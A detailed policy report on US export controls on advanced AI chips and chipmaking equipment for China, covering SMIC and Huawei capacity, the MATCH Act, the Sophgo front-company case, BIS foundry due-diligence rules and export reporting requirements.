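- SemiAnalysis modeled SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.
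- Nikkei Asia's unnamed sources put Chinese capacity at only 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, with plans for 100,000 within one to two years, MForum.ru reported.

Even the lowest of these capacity figures is enough for Bloomberg's number of dies. At 80 large dies per wafer and a 30% yield, each wafer gives 24 good dies, so 1.6 million would take about 5,600 wafers a month, little more than a quarter of 20,000. Other customers want some of the rest. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, aimed to make 500,000 of them in 2026, and phone chips use the same family of processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

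Memory looks like the tighter limit on Huawei's output. By SemiAnalysis's count, about 13 million stacks of HBM had reached China by 2025, most from Samsung, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. Once Huawei uses up that stock, its output will depend on smuggled memory or on Chinese suppliers.

Huawei's individual chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. In *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, the investment newsletter Convequity interprets Huawei's plans and rates the Ascend 950 level with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 of 2022. It expects the Ascend 960 to match Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, has 144 gigabytes of memory and moves 4 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and moves 4.8 terabytes a second. Nvidia now sells Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

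Huawei tries to make up the difference by linking more chips together with fast optical connections, which takes more silicon and electricity for the same work. It is also trying to release chips sooner. Its 2025 schedule put the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). In September 2026 the company said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. These are company plans, and Huawei still has to find the memory for these chips.

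### How the equipment controls leak

SMIC made N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to 3DTested. A ban on sales doesn't affect machines that buyers already have, including the DUV machines that CXMT and YMTC stockpiled. The U.S. House committee's version of the MATCH Act, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would let officials extend its deadline only if they certify that the delay is worth the risk of further stockpiling.

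The rules also leave a gap at plants they don't name, because many equipment controls depend on who is buying and what the plant makes. Supporters of the MATCH Act say that large Chinese chipmakers could buy machines for older factories and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Such a move is technically easy because the same immersion machine can print 28-nanometer chips and, with multiple patterning, 7-nanometer ones. SemiAnalysis notes that Huawei is building its own factories and that export controls don't cover all of them.

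Chipmaking knowledge is even easier to share than machines. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, because the government told it to. Restrictions aimed at SMIC become less effective once other factories can run its processes.

The controls leave a wider gap in servicing. US rules bar the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines that the companies can no longer sell there. Beyond repairs, ASML's engineers and software updates keep overlay error small. This is important to a chipmaker that relies on multiple patterning, because exposing each layer several times leaves little room for misalignment.

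Trade in machine parts is the last gap in the controls and the hardest to police. A Chinese toolmaker doesn't have to learn to make every part of a machine if it can import the difficult ones. The House committee's text lists examples of parts that officials should consider controlling, including light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with static electricity. Banning finished machines but not these parts would help Chinese toolmakers, because they would lose their foreign competitors but keep their suppliers.

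### Chinese lithography, toolmaking and memory

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be fast compared with ASML, which shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, more than a decade before phones used chips made with EUV. A second developer, however, has the advantage of knowing that the design works.

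Huawei expects most of its gains to come from "LogicFolding," which stacks two layers of working circuits and joins them with very fine connections. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050, is in mass production, and Huawei says that transistor density rose by 53.5% (Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026)). That number isn't comparable with a foundry's density figures, because stacking puts more transistors above each square millimeter without making any of them smaller. Counting stacked transistors this way, Huawei aims for 295 million per square millimeter by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner calculated that an AMD processor due in 2026 would already reach 460 million by the same count.

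They also estimate that, with DUV alone, SMIC's successor to N+3 could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, and that the one after that could approach the density of Intel's newest process if SMIC moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. Each would need fourfold patterning on more layers or new manufacturing steps, so chips would cost more and the margin for error would shrink.

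China's progress in DUV machines is harder to judge. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has an immersion scanner, but as of April 2026 nobody had confirmed that a factory was using it in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Decoder reported that Huawei has launched a toolmaking company called SiCarrier, and that Huawei's own factories could come to rival SMIC in capacity. China still makes its advanced chips largely with imported lithography machines, and it has replaced foreign suppliers less in lithography than in the rest of the industry.

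Some physical evidence on memory comes from Huawei's top phone, in which Ahmad and Wagner found ordinary phone memory from both CXMT and Samsung. They judged CXMT's process to be one generation behind the one Samsung has used in volume for the same product line since 2022. HBM is harder to make because connections have to run vertically through the stack of chips. Huawei has announced its own HBM designs, developed with CXMT, but Tom's Hardware called it an open question how quickly CXMT can produce competitive HBM.

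### Whether the controls slowed China or helped it

Huawei's history is the strongest evidence that controls slowed China. In 2020 Huawei was one of the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometer process, alongside Apple, but it lost access late that year. Five years later, its Kirin 9030 still had less dense circuits than the phone chip it was selling in 2020. The gap is mostly due to the loss of TSMC as a supplier, though EUV machines would have made it much easier for SMIC to take TSMC's place.

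Chinese commentators, by contrast, point to SMIC's results. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its profit more than doubled, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Observers quoted there called the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. But SMIC attributed the unexpected growth to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which are mostly made with older processes, so the results are little evidence of progress on advanced ones.

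Without Western chip-design software, Huawei had to develop its own, and it has shipped several phone chips designed with it. In 2025 the United States extended the software restrictions to many more Chinese companies, then lifted them within two months in a trade deal over rare earths. The companies that regained access now know they could lose it again.

Controls on finished chips also gave Huawei customers. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. He must have meant advanced AI chips, since Eastland reported that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of lesser ones to the region in the three months to October.

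ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that tighter equipment controls would speed up China's development of rival machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an interest in making this argument because it would lose sales under those controls. American toolmakers have the opposite interest because they already face restrictions that their Dutch and Japanese competitors don't.

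Without export controls, Chinese chipmakers would probably buy ASML's machines, as they did in large numbers whenever they could, because a factory competing on cost gains nothing by waiting for an inferior domestic tool. The controls therefore deny chipmakers the best machines and give Chinese toolmakers more customers. As a result, chipmakers already face long production times and make chips about four years behind Nvidia's. The extra customers may not matter until the 2030s, when Chinese lithography might be good enough for volume production. If the aim is to slow China, as BIS put it in 2024, the controls have probably worked so far. There is much less evidence that they will permanently keep China from making advanced chips.

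### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would address most of these leaks. It would require a license to send "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, and officials would either deny applications or presume denial, so a company could no longer get a machine by ordering it for an older plant. Both versions of the bill exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

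The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) counts a tool as a chokepoint unless China or another country of concern makes enough of it to meet 75% of those countries' demand. The tool must also be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it in mass production as the market leader's tool. A machine that SMIC uses only because it has nothing better would not meet that standard.

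The Senate text also restricts sales to factories belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and to their subsidiaries and partners. Under the current Entity List, officials must consider affiliates case by case, Tom's Hardware reported, and a company can set up a new affiliate faster than officials can list it. Both versions extend the restrictions to every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. That would cut off foreign parts as well as finished machines, at least where US law can reach the supplier.

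A president could no longer relax the resulting controls alone, so ChinaTalk calls them "almost immutable." But the House committee's version would expire after five years, and any later Congress could amend either version. The committee approved its text 36 to 8 in April 2026, according to BillTrack50.

European governments organized their opposition late. On November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch objections to the U.S. chip export control bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). Days earlier, Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma had told his parliament that his priority was removing the bill from the annual defense act, because it was much more likely to pass as part of that act (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor, refused to soften it for the sake of European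 industry, Digi24 reported.

As of December 3, the bill needed only the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, to enter the final defense package, Eastland reported. The package still needs votes in both chambers and President Trump's signature, and the White House often asks for final changes at this stage. If Trump signs it in late December, the deadline for allies to adopt matching controls would fall between late May and late October 2027, depending on which version's timetable ends up in the law and whether officials grant a waiver. Until then, Chinese companies can keep buying whatever immersion machines the Dutch and Japanese governments will license.

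## How chips are ordered from a foundry under another company's name

The United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, so the orders for the dies that TSMC reportedly made for Huawei's Ascend 910C came from another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC's lead in advanced manufacturing gave Washington little protection in this case, because a foundry can refuse a barred customer's order only if it knows who the order is for.

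### Sophgo's orders and Huawei's processor

Sophgo designs chips and pays foundries to make them. It was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders with TSMC in 2023 and 2024, and TSMC could lawfully make chips for it below the AI thresholds. If TSMC had known how powerful the dies Sophgo ordered would be, or that Huawei would use them, it would have needed a license.

In late 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo at once, according to Tweakers' *TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*, a Dutch account of Reuters reporting. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, and Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Representative John Moolenaar called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" in an August 2026 letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to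 enforce regulation*.

Moolenaar wrote that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies this way. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Young Kim cited a TechInsights figure of about 3 million AI chips in 2024, UDN reported. She probably meant dies. Each 910C contains two, so 3 million would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, close to the 1.6 million that SemiAnalysis thinks China's stock of HBM could supply. At its rumored yield of 30%, SMIC would have needed about 125,000 wafers to make that many dies, which is six months of its entire advanced capacity by the lowest estimate of that capacity.

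BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, along with 15 other companies. Later that year Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and might fine it $1 billion or more. By early December 2026 no penalty or settlement had become public.

The law caps such fines at twice the value of the transaction, so a $1 billion penalty would imply at least $500 million in shipments. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum, as it did in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary without a license, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. But Applied Materials knew that SMIC was its customer. The case against TSMC is harder to make if it rests on what the company should have noticed. An analyst quoted by Reuters thought TSMC could still be liable, because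 the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high.

### Why a foundry may not know what it is making

A foundry can measure every line it prints on a chip and still not know what the finished chip will do. BIS notes that contracts can forbid foundries from analyzing a customer's confidential design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file. The customer may also send the dies to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), which can combine several modest dies into one powerful processor.

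In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign that a product probably needed a license, whatever the customer said about it. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the AI thresholds. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have an OSAT finish the product.

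BIS based its next rule on facts that a foundry can check without trusting the customer. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the number of transistors in the finished package with the packaging company.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The rule, which the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule, took effect in January 2025. It covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. A foundry or OSAT that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip is a data-center processor under the strictest part of entry 3A090. As BIS wrote the rule, the company then needs a license to send the chip anywhere in the world. Many phone and networking chips also fall under the presumption, because it depends on how a chip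 is made and not on what it is for.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized."
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package is below the transistor limit.
- An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

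The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Nobody has to count transistors, because the rule uses an estimate for each die:

transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The total for the package is the sum of the estimates for its dies. The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, so a designer cannot lower the estimate by leaving part of a die empty.

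BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Its list of approved OSATs had 24. An interagency committee decides who joins, considering a company's compliance record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country are ineligible because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. There is no list of approved foundries, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

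Authorized status lets designers that BIS has not yet vetted keep ordering chips. To qualify, a designer must be based in Taiwan or a Country Group A:1 or A:5 country (mostly US allies), have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Designers in these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so BIS expected most orders to go ahead without a license.

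BIS meant this arrangement to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and would have kept its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

### What foundries report about newer customers

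Section 743.9 of the EAR requires foundries to report to BIS every quarter on the AI chips they make for authorized designers. Each report identifies the designer and gives the name and quantity of every chip sold that is, or is presumed to be, a data-center processor. The foundry also completes a vetting form covering whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone in the deal is on a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a buyer who seems to be overpaying or a shipping agent named as the final destination. If an answer raises a concern that the foundry cannot explain, it must investigate before proceeding.

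BIS gave this job to the foundries because few foundries can make such chips, while there are many designers and OSATs. The reported quantities are probably more useful than the forms. A front company can prepare plausible answers, but an unknown designer buying hundreds of thousands of large dies would stand out. But the reports are due a month after each quarter ends, so BIS may not learn of a sale until four months after it happened.

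### One order through the test

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner designs a chip for security cameras and orders it from TSMC on the N6 process. N6 is more advanced than 16/14 nanometers, so the presumption applies. BIS has not approved the designer, and the designer cannot be authorized because Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, so the result depends on the packaging.

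Each die measures 250 square millimeters. Ahmad and Wagner give a density of 107.7 million transistors per square millimeter for N6, so each die has about 27 billion transistors.

| Packaging | Estimated transistors | Under the January 2025 rule as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC packages one die in Taiwan | 27 billion | No license, if TSMC attests to the count | License needed |
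| TSMC packages two dies together in Taiwan | 54 billion | License needed | License needed |
| TSMC ships bare dies to an OSAT that BIS has not approved | Unconfirmed | License needed | License needed |

A German designer placing the same order could ship without a license in every row of the table if the designer was authorized and TSMC filed its reports.

A die of 665 square millimeters, the size of those in the 910C, would have about 72 billion transistors on N6. It would exceed the transistor limit whoever packaged it, and Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could be neither approved nor authorized. The test would therefore have stopped Sophgo's orders even if TSMC had believed everything it was told about the chip. It would not necessarily have stopped the same orders from a Taiwanese company that hid its connection to Huawei, because a foundry can measure a die but has to rely on documents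 to find out who owns its customer.

### Doubts about the rule after May 2025

The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide license requirement. When the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some news reports wrongly said the foundry rule had been withdrawn too. The foundry rule's presumption remained, but it was no longer clear whether TSMC needed a license to send bare dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

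Members of Congress worried most about Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks and other lawmakers asked BIS to tighten the foundry rules so that these subsidiaries could not order AI chips, according to a Reuters report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Kessler told the July hearing that there was no loophole. He said a foundry that makes advanced AI chips for a front company is breaking the rules, and BIS can investigate it. His answer did not settle what a foundry has to do to find out whether its customer is a front company.

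Moolenaar accepted that foundries had generally kept following the rule. He suggested that BIS remove the doubt by either publishing guidance that confirmed the worldwide requirement or formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule and writing the requirement into another part of the EAR. BIS took the second option in November.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

Foundries and OSATs now need a license to ship a presumed AI chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also removes both packaging attestations for any designer that is located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or whose ultimate parent is based in any of those places. The Malaysian camera company therefore loses its only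 way to avoid a license, however small its chip.

Location and parentage are separate tests, so a design office in Singapore can fail the location test even if its parent company is Dutch. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises foundries and chip packaging and testing companies (OSATs) to rescreen their existing design customers on both tests.

Israel has many chip designers and is a close US partner, but it is outside the groups whose companies can be authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says Israeli designers of advanced chips will "immediately experience disruption" unless BIS has already approved them. A foundry now needs a license even to send an unapproved Israeli company's AI chip back to Israel. Designers can apply for approval, but Kessler told the July hearing that BIS had more work than its staff could handle.

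BIS says it made the change because companies in certain countries seek to use advanced factories in third countries, and the US government wants "critical oversight" of them. In 2025 it had already called the danger "not hypothetical," because it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Requiring a license moves the decision from the foundry, which earns money from the order, to officials who can consult intelligence that foundries don't have.

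Lawyers who advise the industry object to the rule's cost and speed. Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden for designers, foundries and OSATs. Morrison Foerster says some provisions were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries. The rule is already in force, though companies can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS has argued that its reporting requirements cost little because they apply to few foundries. That argument is weaker for an Israeli startup that must itself bear the cost of the delay, even though there is no evidence against it.

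The rule favors the Taiwanese company with a hidden owner over the honest Malaysian one. Under the April 2026 schedule, that advantage shrinks after December 31, because any designer that wants authorized status will have to apply for approval, and the status will lapse 180 days later. Officials will then have to review the designer's ownership, though they may still miss a well-hidden owner.

### The suspended Affiliates Rule

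BIS has also tried to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Historically, a legally separate subsidiary escaped the Entity List's restrictions unless BIS had listed it too. The Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, automatically extends those restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies, directly or through other companies (Federal Register, 2025). BIS adds the owners' stakes together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026).

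BIS suspended the rule for one year on November 10, 2025, and on November 5, 2026, extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects both dates to the US-China trade truce, in which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths. The rule will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts, so whether exporters must check for listed owners depends partly on trade negotiations.

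For AI chips the rule would add little, because the controls already cover any company whose ultimate parent is in China. It matters more for goods that need a license only because the buyer is on the Entity List, such as less advanced chips and some machine parts. The rule also considers only share ownership, not other forms of control. A company on the Entity List would not trigger it by choosing another firm's directors while owning 40% of that firm, or by paying an independent designer to place an order.

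## What serial numbers and export reports record

The foundry and ownership rules limit who can order or buy an advanced chip. After the sale, officials rely on tracing to find out where the chip went.

Tracing a server found in Shenzhen back to the company that diverted it requires four things. Each server must have an identity bound to its hardware, or its serial number may belong to a different machine. Somebody must have recorded every handover, or the trail will end at an honest buyer who resold the server. Somebody must check the records against the servers themselves, because a file can still list a server at a Malaysian data center years after it has left. And any mismatch must reach the authorities while they can still act on it.

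The records required under US rules cover the first sale abroad fairly well, but they do much less to identify the particular machine sold or track it afterward.

### Numbers on the case, the board and the chip

The server maker puts a serial number on the case, usually on a label. Anyone can read it without opening or switching on the machine, so it is the easiest number to check and also the easiest to fake. US prosecutors allege in one indictment that smugglers used hairdryers to move labels from genuine servers to dummies, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). Even a genuine label on a genuine case proves little about the contents, because someone can remove the processors, which account for most of an AI server's value, and leave the case in its rack.

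Each processor board has its own number as well. Nvidia prints it on the board and stores it electronically, so the company's management software can read it from a running server. To check it, an inspector has to open the server or trust the output of a computer that the owner controls. A server's board numbers also change legitimately when technicians replace faulty boards, so a list of them stays accurate only if someone updates it after each replacement.

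A manufacturer can also write an identifier into the silicon by burning out microscopic fuses. This number stays with the chip when it is moved to another board, and it can't be peeled off like a label. It can be read only while the chip is running, and the reading passes through the owner's software. A chip can give stronger proof of its identity by signing a message with a secret key stored in the silicon, and some proposals would also use such keys to check its location.

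### The supercomputer reports of the 1990s

An existing EAR rule requires exporters to report serial numbers. In the 1990s, after Washington relaxed controls on computer exports, American machines turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 1998 by requiring companies to notify the government before exporting powerful computers to countries that raised proliferation concerns, and by directing the Commerce Department to check on the machines after delivery.

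Section 743.2 of the EAR, reproduced in eCFR's *High performance computers*, keeps the reporting part of that system. The exporter must give BIS the end user's name, address and contact person, the date, the license number, and the computers' model and serial numbers. It must also name the carrier and give the number of the air waybill or bill of lading, the carrier's own document for the shipment. BIS can use that number to check the exporter's report against the records of a company that had no part in the sale. For sales to China, the exporter adds the number of the Chinese end-user certificate. The report is due by the last day of the month after the export.

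The rule's designers had small numbers of expensive machines in mind. Each page of an older reporting form, *Form BIS-742S*, has room for two entries with one serial-number box apiece, and BIS estimated that a response would take 15 minutes. But an order for a single AI data center can include thousands of servers. Section 743.2 still has exporters send the report by courier to a room in the Commerce Department.

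It also does not cover most of today's trade in AI chips. It applies only to "Computer Tier 3," an older grouping of countries that includes China, Russia and much of the Middle East and Central Asia, but not Malaysia or Singapore. It also applies only to computers above a certain "adjusted peak performance," which counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. Simulations of nuclear explosions need that precision, but AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a server can have a very high TPP and a modest score on the older measure. The duty falls on the exporter, who does not have to report what the buyer does with the computer afterward.

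Anyone applying for a license to send such a computer to a Tier 3 country must also include a security plan signed by the end user, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile. This requirement covers reexports and in-country transfers too, but only if the seller applies for a license.

BIS asks for serial numbers on some goods that are much cheaper than AI chips. Under BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, a company that ships more than 100 thermal-imaging binoculars of a certain type to an allied country such as Germany, without an individual license, must report the serial number of each unit that has one. Under the same part of the EAR, foundries have to report AI chips only by model and quantity.

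### The five-country license and its monthly reports

BIS chose to count chips when it extended reporting in November 2026. The new reports accompany the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which also covers transfers within those countries. National Law Review noted that the four Southeast Asian countries had become top-ten importers of the most advanced US chips in the years after Washington tightened its controls on China, though much of that demand came from data centers that rented computing power to Chinese customers.

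Officials review each application case by case. They consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig. A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on its government's conduct. The Commerce secretary can add more countries to the list, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion. Shipments already in transit when the rule came out did not need a new license if they arrived within 30 days, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

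Sellers to companies with a US headquarters or parent still need no license under this provision, but they must file monthly reports under a new Section 743.10. The exclusion is a sensible way to sort risks, since the US government can punish an American parent far more easily than a Malaysian company with no American business. But it depends on who really owns the recipient, which foundries also have trouble establishing about their customers.

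Greenberg Traurig lists what each report must contain:

- every party to the transaction and its role, with the headquarters of parent companies and the recipient's ultimate parent
- the final destination, and any end user other than the recipient
- the control-list classification, product name, stock-keeping unit (SKU), TPP and quantity of each product
- the date of each export, reexport or in-country transfer

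The list does not include serial numbers. An SKU is a seller's code for a version of a product, so identical servers share the same one. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the duty as covering the items, their TPP, the parties and the destination, and does not mention serial numbers either.

BIS can add up how many processors each company has received and ask whether the company has the buildings, electricity and customers to use them. But it cannot look up a particular server found in Shenzhen. An investigator with the serial number would have to ask the manufacturer which distributor bought the server, then ask the distributor who its customer was, and so on down the chain. The monthly reports would help by showing which buyers received that model and when, but the records linking a buyer to that particular machine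 would be in private companies' files.

Adding serial numbers to the reports would probably take little extra work, since manufacturers already need the numbers for warranty claims and the reports are already monthly. The benefit would depend on how often someone used the numbers to check the machines.

Singapore and Malaysia have responded cautiously to the American rules. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was more concerned about chips used by local companies and data centers than about those that pass through, and that it knows "exactly how they are deployed" locally, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the rules but said their effect on individual companies was unclear. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center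 investment since 2021, so licensing delays could be expensive.

### What exporters must show before sending H200s to China

The January 2026 rule for the H200 and similar chips put far more conditions on direct sales to China. An application qualifies for case-by-case review only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, while AMD's MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit. The bandwidth limit covers memory outside the processor's package as well as the HBM inside it, so moving memory off the package does not avoid it. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States, which rules out a new chip designed for Chinese buyers.

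The rule also caps volume. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the TPP of the same product that customers in the United States have received since it went on sale there. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The cap will eventually stop rising as American customers move to newer chips. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them, which could be hard to demonstrate because TSMC's most advanced lines are full.

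Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. This forces chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China.

The laboratory can test a representative sample of its own choosing, and the rule sets no minimum size. A random sample of 30 chips would miss every over-limit chip only about 4% of the time if one chip in ten were over the limit, but about 74% of the time if one in a hundred were. Sampling is probably good enough here, because the most likely violation is a whole product that exceeds its stated performance.

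The remaining conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer will rent out computing power, the exporter must list the remote users it expects who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The buyer may not give military users access, and it may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

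Most of this information comes from the buyer, and the exporter has few ways to check it once the chips are in China. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. The conditions don't require the exporter to list serial numbers or report on the chips after delivery.

Section 743.2 may partly fill the gap, because China is in Computer Tier 3 and the H200 is also fast at 64-bit arithmetic. A licensed H200 server going to Shanghai could therefore need a report that includes its serial number. If the same server goes to an American company's data center in Malaysia, which BIS considers a diversion risk, the required report doesn't have to include the serial number.

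### Export filings and company records

Exporters also file an electronic declaration through the government's Automated Export System for most goods of significant value that leave the country. It lists the exporter, the recipient, the country of final destination, and the goods' description, quantity, value and license information. BIS estimates that a filing takes three minutes. The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations, which set the declaration's contents, require an identification number for a used car but no serial number for an AI server.

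The Census Bureau collects the filings for trade statistics, and other agencies use them for enforcement. BIS also uses them to compile its international reports on conventional arms. Federal law bars the government from disclosing individual filings unless the Commerce secretary decides that secrecy would harm the national interest, according to a federal document on OMB.report. Nvidia therefore cannot use them to learn where its distributors sent their servers.

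Export filings are supposed to show where goods are going. Public sales figures are a poor substitute because they can show where a company sent the invoice instead. Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its revenue, but only 1% of its chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics cited by HeadTopics. Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries.

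Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep export records, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years. The period starts again if the company learns that someone has reexported or diverted the goods. These files are often more useful to investigators than anything the exporter sends to BIS, because they include emails and shipping instructions that weren't written for officials. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS also expects sellers to keep evidence of how a foreign data center checks its own customers, and to warn buyers that some later changes of use need permission, as National Law Review explained.

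An exporter in California has good reason to keep these files because BIS can demand them and punish the company if they are missing, but a reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American business faces much less risk of punishment.

### One server's paper trail

Suppose an American distributor ships a server with eight H100s on December 10, 2026, to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Texas company. Three months later the subsidiary sells it to a Malaysian company, which flies it to Shenzhen in June. The law requires paperwork at each step:

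| Handover | Required paperwork | Who files it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor ships the server to the subsidiary | Export filing before departure; monthly report by January 4 | Distributor | Census Bureau; BIS |
| Subsidiary sells it to the Malaysian company | BIS license | Subsidiary | BIS |
| Malaysian company flies it to Shenzhen | BIS license; notice to Malaysia 30 days ahead | Malaysian company | BIS; Malaysian trade ministry |

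The distributor will almost certainly make the export filing, because it could otherwise lose what is in effect its license to trade with the United States, and because the airline needs proof of the filing before it takes the cargo. The monthly report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

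The trail is likely to end with the sale inside Malaysia. The server may never leave its rack, so no airline or customs officer is involved, and the buyer and seller may be the only ones who know. The subsidiary needs a license for the sale. If the buyer had an American parent, the subsidiary would have to report the sale instead, because the reporting duty also covers reexporters and people who transfer goods within a country, as Morrison Foerster pointed out.

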